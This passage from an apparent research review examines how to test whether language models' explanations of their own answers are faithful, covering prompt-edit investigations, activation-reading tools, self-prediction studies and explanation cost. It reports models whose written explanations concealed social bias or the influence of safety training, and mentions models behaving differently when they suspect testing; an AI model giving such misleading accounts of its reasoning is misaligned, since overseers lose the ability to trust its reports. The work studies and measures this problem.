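| Cut the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
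| Insert a mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Reword the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Compare input contributions | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

On simple facts, the dots test was the best of the five for Qwen but the worst for Gemma. No test was significantly better than chance on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The rewording test was the most dependable, beating chance in five of eight comparisons across four tasks, but never by much.

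Two tests of explanations written after the answer, one based on simulatability and one on inserted words, scored almost zero. Their ratings are so coarse that the true and the false explanation often get the same one, and the scoring counts a tie as a failure. The low scores therefore don't mean that the tests rated false explanations higher. Zaman and Srivastava found that versions of the reasoning tests with continuous scores did much better than pass-or-fail versions.

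The experiment also depends on the models adopting the false beliefs. They apparently did for simple facts, because they nearly always assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. For analogies such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to…", they favoured the supposedly faithful explanation less than half the time, so the results for that task are doubtful. The models were also small, and the main experiments used synthetic explanations made to match each false belief, rather than explanations the models wrote. The results are therefore good evidence that these tests can fail, but they don't show how often the tests fail on the leading models of 2026.

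### Several mechanisms that pass the same test

Looking inside the model may not settle these disputes, because tests for causal abstraction, which swap internal states, can also support more than one answer.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks had learned Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false, such as "exactly one of A and B is true". A program could compute this function by checking that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check whether either "A without B" or "B without A" holds. Both methods always give the same result, through different intermediate steps.

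Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour and several interpretations of a single circuit. Several programs also passed the causal test on the same network, and one program could match different parts of it. The usual criteria therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation, even when researchers can check every candidate, and two teams could follow the accepted procedure correctly but report different mechanisms. Large language models may not have as many rival explanations for each behaviour, and further tests might rule out some of the candidates.

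*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if the map from a network's activations to a program's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any program under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so that no information about the input is lost. Researchers usually require the map to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not.

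In their experiments, a language model had to work out from a sentence who receives something. When the map was flexible enough, randomly initialized models, which had learned nothing, appeared to implement a program for the task with 100% accuracy on the swaps. This perfect score was misleading because the map was performing the computation that the researchers would have credited to the model.

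The theorem makes causal abstraction uninformative only when nothing limits the map. Sutter and colleagues say that the problem does not arise in this form for linear maps, so the theorem does not undermine experiments that use them, such as the one in which Llama added six to eight to find the month six months after August. But there is evidence that models store some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex the map may be. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, which may help. A report on a mechanism could therefore state how complex the map had to be and whether the same kind of map also succeeds on an untrained network.

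### Explanations for a particular listener

Some researchers doubt that a good explanation can be independent of its audience. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from counterfactual explanations, which cite facts that would have changed the outcome if they had been different. They argue that one must also consider how strongly the listener already believes each fact an explanation could cite.

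Which facts an explanation should mention does depend on the listener. A doctor who has just read the nurse's note knows that it is short but not that its length affected the rating. A developer who knows that the model favours short notes may not know that this one was short. The best explanation for one would tell the other nothing new. Listeners may also want different comparisons, and "why low risk and not high?" can have a different answer from "why low risk and not medium?"

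The truth of an explanation still doesn't depend on the listener. If a longer note would have changed the rating, that is true whether the explanation is for the doctor or the developer. A test can therefore check each claim without considering the audience, then measure how useful the explanation is to a specified audience. Counterfactual simulatability already measures this usefulness by comparing an observer's predictions with and without the explanation.

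### Explanations judged by their use

Herrewijnen and colleagues question whether the existing tests suit explanations that language models write about themselves. The same prompt can produce different answers, and removing a comma can change an answer. They also note that many tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, which isn't true of the two cues in the exam question. They propose also judging such explanations by whether people can act on them. For example, a model might present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that these texts aren't explanations at all, because they don't reflect the process behind the output, but thinks they can still encourage critical thinking.

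An argument can be useful whatever its origin. If the model writes that the ECG is normal, the doctor can look at the ECG and decide how much that matters. But the doctor wouldn't know how much to trust the rating, or whether the model will rate the next patient differently because a nurse writes more. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want to use these explanations for auditing and debugging, where a false account of the cause would lead people to look for the fault in the wrong place. They concede that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and call usefulness a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. Their proposal therefore adds a requirement without removing the need for an objective test.

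### What an agreed test would need

The teams would first have to agree on a claim specific enough to test, such as "without the professor's opinion, the model would usually have answered differently" rather than "the professor's opinion mattered". They would also have to settle on the inputs, how to change them and how large an effect must be to count. When any one of several cues could be enough to produce the answer, they should remove the cues separately and together. In the exam example, removing both cues would reveal an influence that removing either one alone would not.

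The test should also check whether the answer still agrees with the explanation after the explanation is changed. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) studies models that write an intermediate record, from which a fixed rule gives the correct decision. A model's decision may match its record even if the model took a shortcut and ignored the record. The stricter score therefore counts only the cases in which the model's decision matches the original record and, after a researcher changes the record, its new decision matches the changed version. If 90 out of 100 decisions match at first but only 40 of those cases also match after the change, the score is 0.40.

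Before relying on a test, researchers should try it on explanations they know to be true or false, as Zaman and Srivastava did, and on the kind of model they intend to study. They should repeat each measurement over several runs and wordings. They will probably need more than one test, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) concludes that no single measure suffices for every task and application. It would be better to report the results separately, because averaging them would hide the differences in what the tests measure.

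Averages over cases can be just as misleading. GPT-3.5 had the highest average score on the social bias questions, but its explanations also concealed social bias most often. GPT-4o's explanations more often concealed the effect of safety training, which Matton and colleagues suggest may be less harmful. Or suppose that one model's explanations mislead doctors in 2% of cases for every kind of patient, while another's mislead them in only 1% of cases overall, all involving patients with unusually short notes. If 2% of cases have such notes, the second model has the better average, but its explanations mislead doctors in half of the cases with short notes.

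An agreed test should therefore report the worst result among groups chosen in advance, along with the average. It can't cover the worst case over all possible inputs, and even a single group needs many cases. If explanations show no failures in 30 randomly chosen cases, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to about 1% would take 300 cases without a failure. Matton and colleagues used 30 social bias questions across nine categories, or about three per category, which is enough to discover a pattern of unfaithfulness but not to rule one out.

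## Do explanations from inside the model add to what the transcript shows?

Once researchers can score explanations, they can also check which sources of explanation are worth the effort. Reading a model's activations requires the model's weights and usually a specially trained tool, while reading the transcript, the text of what the user wrote and the model replied, requires neither. The extra effort is worthwhile only if the activations reveal something about the cause of the behaviour that a careful reader of the transcript would miss. Likewise, a model's account of itself is more useful than an outsider's only if it draws on information the outsider lacks.

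*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised early doubts. It found that, for some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could get from the input text. *Would this change your answer?* tested the question much more broadly, on behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. Its authors had helped to develop both activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want these tools to fail.

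### Finding causes by editing prompts

The researchers built an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for recognizing the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
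3. *Investigate.* Claude edits the prompt to test a possible cause, and the model answers the new version another 30 times. A second Claude model applies the yes/no question to each answer. Claude usually tries 10 to 15 edits.
4. *Verify.* A judge model checks whether each edit changed what it was meant to change, and whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

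randomNum(max, min) = floor(r × max) + min

Here r is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 answers contained this kind of mistake. When Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had evidently relied on the usual meanings of "max" and "min", although "max" is not the maximum here.

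Other edits ruled out rival explanations. Gemma was still wrong about 93% of the time when it saw the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code was not the cause. Adding a comment that explained each parameter reduced the error rate only to 73%. With the names "upper" and "lower", the rate was 57%, which suggests that any names implying a range can cause the mistake.

An investigation costs one or two dollars, much less than a specialist's time. Many of the explanations probably miss part of the cause, so the researchers don't treat them as certain. They extract claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points", and label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more and false if by 15 or less. The labels depend on measurements, not on whether Claude understood the behaviour.

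### Three tools and no improvement

The main test measured whether tools that read activations help in judging these claims. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It then did the same with up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, and includes repeats of the test with two other predictors in place of Claude.

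| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3 8B. It also held when the researchers allowed between two and ten calls, let the predictor read more or fewer tokens, or included claims they had filtered out as vague or hard to reproduce. Using Claude Fable 5 overnight to try to improve each tool's prompts and settings did not help either.

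The transcript left room for the tools to add something, because Opus was right about only three quarters of the claims. Even written reasoning can leave out the cause of a model's answer. Qwen3 8B, asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, reasoned that *Phineas and Ferb* was a big hit. It chose the show in all 30 answers when the show was first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when the researchers moved it to the end. The tools gave no benefit on transcripts with written reasoning either.

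The tools changed the predictor's estimates, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that Gemma was representing MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

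In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user hadn't named one. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Overall, the natural-language autoencoder made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, but accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%.

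This is probably because the descriptions mention the parts of an explanation without connecting them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the descriptions that the predictor read explicitly stated the cause for only three (0.6%). The figure rose to 1.2% when the search covered the descriptions of every token. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by 0.001.

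Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using natural-language autoencoders to generate hypotheses, a use the main test doesn't measure. The CHIVE researchers therefore took four cases from that work, including the unexpected Russian replies and the tool that returned 492. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for five guesses at the cause. In every case, both models included the cause the autoencoder had revealed among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the hard part in these cases seems to have been choosing between hypotheses, which the main test does measure.

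### What the comparison leaves out

The predictors were allowed to read activations but not change them, because altering a model's internal state can come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to forecast. The comparison therefore doesn't test swapping internal states, which provided the best evidence for mechanisms such as Llama's addition of months. It doesn't test attribution graphs either. The best possible score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

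The choice of behaviours matters more, because CHIVE keeps only behaviour whose cause someone can demonstrate by editing the prompt. The cause is therefore usually visible in the transcript, and anyone who can run the model can make the edit themselves, with little need for a tool. These tools have done better on models with planted flaws, where an activation may contain something absent from the prompt. They would be most valuable for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. The researchers regard their result as evidence against the tools on those harder questions too. This seems fair, because there is little reason to trust a tool to find unknown causes if it can't identify known ones.

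Internal evidence can still add detail after an edit to the prompt has shown that something affects the answer. Im and colleagues asked two models to judge moral dilemmas and added a suggestion that each story's author was in the wrong. The suggestion reduced a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, and a small Gemma model's from 76.2% to 72.6%. Of 500 responses from each model, 113 from DeepSeek and 4 from Gemma openly acknowledged the suggestion.

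To trace its influence, they kept a response fixed and compared the probabilities of each next word with and without the suggestion in the prompt. Their trained module picked out two unexpected places, the words of the question and "filler" tokens such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Copying activations at those places between runs of the original models reproduced a substantial part of the suggestion's effect. In one example, copying activations from the run without the suggestion made Gemma more likely to write that an apology left the author feeling "guilt" and less likely to write "suspicious".

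A reader of the transcript could not have found this route. But Im and colleagues already knew about the suggestion, and comparing answers with and without it was enough to show that it had an effect.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

A model's own account might contain information that neither a transcript nor an outside tool provides. A model has privileged access when it has information about its own workings that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual test for this in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether a number would be even or what the second letter would be. They also trained a different model to predict the same kinds of properties of the first model's answers. If both models learned only from the examples, neither should have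 a consistent advantage on new prompts.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own behaviour (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o's (36.6%), so general ability doesn't explain the difference. More examples hardly helped the model predicting another's behaviour, whose accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

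Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally compute "Fuji" and then report "u", while another model might continue with a different mountain. This would also explain why self-prediction failed for long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review it would write, because a model can't compute a whole review before its first word. But self-prediction had no advantage when the question was whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change an answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

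Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find that a model had an advantage in predicting how hints affected its own answers. They added lines such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen was right only 8.9% of the time, so any privileged access it had to its own computations was of little use before training.

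Another of their results complicates the idea of self-knowledge. When they trained models to describe features inside Llama 3.1 8B, the older Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, and both did better than Qwen and a Llama with 70 billion weights. Having similar activations seems to matter more here than being the same model, so a closely related model can also have the supposedly private information.

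*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tested whether trained explanations follow a model's behaviour when it changes. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on explanations of its earlier behaviour, and its behaviour then drifted during training. On hint questions where the old explanation no longer fitted, Qwen's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. Changes to its activations that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation (correlation 0.89), as one would expect if both use the same internal information. The effect disappeared when training included no penalty for drifting too far, and each model learned only one narrow task.

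Mayne and colleagues used no training. They compared each model's own explanations with those from models in other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored higher in all five families, by between 1.7 points of NSG for Gemma 3 and 4.3 points for GPT-5, even when the outside models were stronger. The Gemma models write no hidden reasoning before they answer, so the advantage can't come entirely from a model rereading its own reasoning.

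The outsiders in this comparison had a difficult task, however, because each had explained its own answer and had not studied the other model. The result shows that explanations contain something specific to the model that wrote them, but an outsider with plenty of examples of that model's behaviour might do just as well.

### Training on CHIVE's experiments

The CHIVE researchers gave their outsider such examples. They first trained Qwen3 8B and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B each to read one of its own transcripts and predict whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. Both improved substantially on new investigations, including some based on a different source of prompts. They also improved on questions with planted hints, which were not in the training data. Hase and Potts had found no such transfer between hinted and ordinary questions, so this is good evidence that varied training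 data help.

But the trained models did only about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They scored slightly higher on the unfiltered claims, by 0.015 and 0.033. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific statements that were often wrong.

To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about themselves and on the same number about each other. Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the reverse was also true.

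Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also found that training improved self-prediction without a consistent own-model advantage. Even strong models make simple mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted that a request to name three variables "for_", "while_" and "range_" would not affect whether its code used loops, but the share of its answers with loops rose from two in five to five in five.

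| Test | What the explainer predicts | What the outsider has | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, short answers | A property such as the second letter | Training examples about the target | 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama |
| Binder and colleagues, hints and challenges | Whether the answer changes | Training examples about the target | None |
| Li and colleagues, hints | Whether the answer changes, and to what | Training examples about the target | 25 points |
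| Mayne and colleagues | Nothing; it writes an explanation for a predictor | Only its own matching answer | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |
| CHIVE | Whether an edit changes a behaviour | Training examples and the full transcript | None |

Other recent work is just as divided. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies, although the ability doesn't readily transfer between tasks. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares twelve models' descriptions of themselves with predictions from an outside view, and concludes that models' self-descriptions are generic. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

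### What could reconcile the results

Self-simulation accounts for much of the pattern. A model can compute a single letter or word internally, so it has an advantage over an outside explainer when the question is about a short answer. In CHIVE, the answers are often hundreds of words long, and the explainers must predict how often some behaviour would appear in them. CHIVE also shows both explainers a full response from the target, which may give the outsider much of the information it would otherwise lack.

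Too little training is another possible explanation. The CHIVE paper suggests that a model must learn how the target usually behaves before it can benefit from any private signal. It can learn this quickly when there is only one kind of hint, but 23,944 examples may not be enough for thousands of different behaviours.

Neither idea explains why Binder and colleagues found no advantage with hints while Li and colleagues found a large one. They used different models and somewhat different tasks, and the effect may be fragile. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also warns that a model may predict itself better than another model does because of inherent differences between the two, without any introspection.

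Even a real advantage might be less useful than it sounds. If the hospital asked its model whether a longer note would change the rating, the model might answer correctly by computing the new rating internally, which doesn't require identifying what caused the rating. The hospital could get the same answer by running the model on a longer note, and either way somebody would first have to think of testing length.

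In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) draw a similar distinction. They argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its internal states, not just use them. They also re-examined experiments in which models had apparently learned to report on their activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models, so the reports could have been based on the input alone.

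### An experiment that would decide

Li and colleagues and the CHIVE researchers both used Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B but got opposite results, so it makes sense to start with these two models. Researchers could train each model to explain itself and the other, and separately vary the length of the answers, the variety of behaviours, and whether the explainer sees the target's response. They should keep adding training examples until the model explaining the other stops improving. They should also report separately on edits whose effects neither a strong reader of the transcript nor a simple classifier of the input can predict, because a model's privileged access to itself would matter most there.

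If self-simulation explains the advantage, the advantage should shrink as answers get longer, however much training the models receive. If CHIVE's models needed more data, an advantage should appear on long answers as they train on more examples. If it never appears, models probably have no privileged access that matters for ordinary conversations.

The experiment should include a third explainer, an outsider that also receives the target model's activations. If this outsider predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target does, the target's advantage would consist of information that a tool can read, and developers could get that information without relying on the target's self-reports.

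## Can an explanation be readable, complete and affordable at once?

People must be able to understand an explanation and afford to produce it, whether it comes from a transcript or from activations. These two requirements, human interpretability and scalability, tend to conflict with expressiveness. A form of explanation that can describe anything a model does may yield accounts that are too long to read or too expensive to produce. The accounts may also rely on ideas the reader doesn't have, which more time and money would not automatically supply.

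### Chess concepts missing from human games

The best evidence on this mismatch of concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. AlphaZero isn't a language model, but chess makes it easy to test whether people have learned from it, by checking whether they start to find its moves.

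AlphaZero shares many concepts with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from the network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for the concepts it doesn't share. At one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's own games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games, which suggested that its play contained something human play lacked. They then searched for particular concepts in three stages:

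1. *Contrast.* AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred (z⁺) with those along worse ones (z⁻). They looked for the simplest direction v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, so that the better plan always scored at least as high. They used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve concepts it had learned late.
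2. *Teachability.* They checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know a concept could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. *Novelty.* They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived.

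Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This exchange leaves White better off if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it isn't. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

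The grandmasters called some of the ideas "not natural" and hard to spot even after seeing the solutions. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in a position, and that AlphaZero relates concepts to positions more flexibly. The sample was very small, and the lesson may only have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. The researchers argue that players this experienced look for unusual moves anyway, but they did not test the grandmasters with random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, as they had when teaching the weaker version of AlphaZero.

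Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. The researchers describe the bishop concept vaguely and concede that it isn't clear what its puzzles have in common. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to use a concept that nobody could state. That is good enough for winning games, but a doctor can't object to a model's reason for a rating unless somebody can state that reason.

### Teaching people what a machine knows

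Later evidence that people can learn from machines is less direct. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fate of each part of the board depended on the other parts in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" rose from about 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019, after the program AlphaGo beat a top professional. Recent professionals play with only slightly less tension than the engine Leela Zero. But the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo's victory, and the researchers did not test what players had learned from engines. The results are consistent with players gradually adopting a machine's style, which they could do without understanding the reasons for it.

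A stronger model is not necessarily a better teacher. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 118 people worked out a strategy with a language model and then carried it out alone. People generally did better after working with models that scored higher on benchmarks, but there were large exceptions.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that models teach people through conversation. For example, a chess program that could talk would find out what a player already understood, introduce a new concept under an invented name and set puzzles on it, while the player asked questions. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) also argues for new words, partly because familiar ones encourage people to see what they expect in a machine's concept.

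An experiment with a small model shows why this is a real danger. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes training a new word into Gemma 3 4B, without changing the rest of the model, so that using the word in a request produced a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, its list included "lack". *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports that the request "Give me a lack answer" also made answers much shorter, an effect that an English speaker would not have guessed.

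### A fixed vocabulary or free text

The same problem arises in choosing between sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation with features from a fixed dictionary, and tools that describe it in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that dictionaries have unpredictable gaps. If the hospital's dictionary had no feature for the length of a note, an explanation of the "low risk" rating might list "routine complaint" and "end of document" but not length. A fixed dictionary is more objective, though, because anyone who uses it will get the same features with the same strengths.

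Free text can name the note's length, but its meaning is less certain. "Brief note" might mean that the model encoded the length, or only that the wording resembled other brief notes. Good reconstruction doesn't settle the meaning either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while 99.3% of its statements are implausible. A sensible compromise is to use free text to suggest an explanation and features to check it. Anthropic's researchers did roughly this when they investigated the tool that returned 492.

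A fixed vocabulary is readable only if its labels are right, and people can't write millions of labels by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the task for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a label. It then used only the label to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the label scored higher the better the predictions matched the real activations. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the labels more strictly by checking whether a neuron responded to everything its label covered and nothing else, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model used the concept. They found the high error rates that Anwar and colleagues cited, and also that the neurons had little or no effect on how the model used the concepts in their labels.

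Automated labelling now uses much better models and can describe whole groups of connected parts, but the evidence for its accuracy is still limited. For instance, the rating of Steerling's concept names doesn't show that a name covers every case, so it is closer to Bills's test than to Huang's. Even a 5% error rate would leave 800,000 false labels in a dictionary of 16 million features.

### Long accounts and their readers

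Even with perfect labels, a complete account may be too long to use. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that people looking for errors in long written reasoning felt overloaded and wanted shorter versions with the assumptions and turning points highlighted. But some began with the model's plan, others with its key assumptions or results, and others with signs of difficulty such as repetition. A single summary would probably have left out something one of these groups needed.

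Better organization might make a long account easier to use. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divided a model's solutions to mathematics problems into self-contained steps. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on. These solutions were roughly 1,090 tokens long, compared with 345 for ordinary ones. Eighty people each checked four solutions, two of them wrong. Those who saw the structured version rated it more useful (5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.4). But they judged the solutions correctly 62% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary version, a difference that could be due to chance. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure.

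Reading everything also doesn't guarantee understanding. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. They removed one sentence at a time, had the model write the later sentence again, and counted the removed sentence as an influence if the meaning changed. Eighty people then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer did not help. On the questions where at least half of the people agreed, the most popular answer was right 40% of the time.

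One of the questions suggests a less alarming interpretation. The model had to work out how far James runs in a week, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Removing the sentence that restated the length of a sprint probably made no difference because the model could still read the figure in the original problem. The same difficulty arose with the professor's opinion and the answer key, where removing either cue left the answer unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that people misjudge what prompts a model's next sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model reached its answer.

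### Whether explanations help people predict a model

A short explanation could still be useful if it helped people predict what the model would do. The 28 people in Hong and Roth's study became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations but only 2 percentage points more accurate. Their accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers had changed the original question.

| Change to the question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
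|---|---|---|
| Add relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replace a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Reverse an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Change a quantifier, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

The first four changes are "pragmatic perturbations", which Hong and Roth based on a theory of how people cooperate in conversation. With 100 predictions in each row, people made only about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 when they had explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. When Hong and Roth reversed an assumption, for instance by turning a question about the king of France into one about a president, people did worse than guessing even with the explanation.

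Language models that made the same kind of prediction seemed to benefit far more than people did. Averaged over question types and the models that wrote the explanations, a weaker judge gained about 30 points and a stronger one about 15. The judges could decline to predict, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. Even so, developers who rely on these judges' scores could greatly overestimate how much their explanations help people.

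People also wrote down the reasons for their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. When they contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail, people abandoned correct predictions. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a reader inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. For the hospital, "short notes lower the rating" would therefore be more useful than a longer paragraph about the patient, provided it was true.

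### The price of covering everything

Some methods are expensive to set up but cheap to reuse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, which took 40 billion tokens to train. Each feature needs one set of weights to detect it in an activation and another to rebuild the activation from it. Kimi K3's activations contain 7,168 numbers, so a dictionary of the same size for just one of its layers would have

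2 × 16 million × 7,168 ≈ 229 billion weights

Dictionaries for all 93 layers would have about 21 trillion weights, more than seven times as many as the model. Researchers can cover fewer layers, but they may miss steps that happen in the layers they leave out.

Labour is the main expense in explaining many behaviours. OpenAI's researchers spent about a day interpreting each circuit by hand, in small models designed to have simple circuits. At that rate, one specialist would need about 40 years to explain ten thousand answers. CHIVE's automated experiments cost one or two dollars per behaviour, or $10,000 to $20,000 for ten thousand. These experiments are much cheaper because they find which changes to a prompt alter the behaviour, without tracing the mechanism.

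Natural-language autoencoders avoid most of the labour but need a lot of computation. The verbalizer is about as large as the model it describes, and in Bazzani and Mossing's version it writes up to 150 tokens about each activation. Describing every token of a transcript could therefore take 150 times as many tokens as the transcript contains.

To reduce this cost, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a window of w neighbouring tokens and described the average:

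average = (1/w) × sum of h/|h| over the window

where h is the activation for one token and |h| is its length as a vector. A transcript of 10,240 tokens would then need only 40 descriptions if each window covered 256 tokens. But information found at a single token makes up only 1/256 of such an average, whereas information found at every token keeps its full share.

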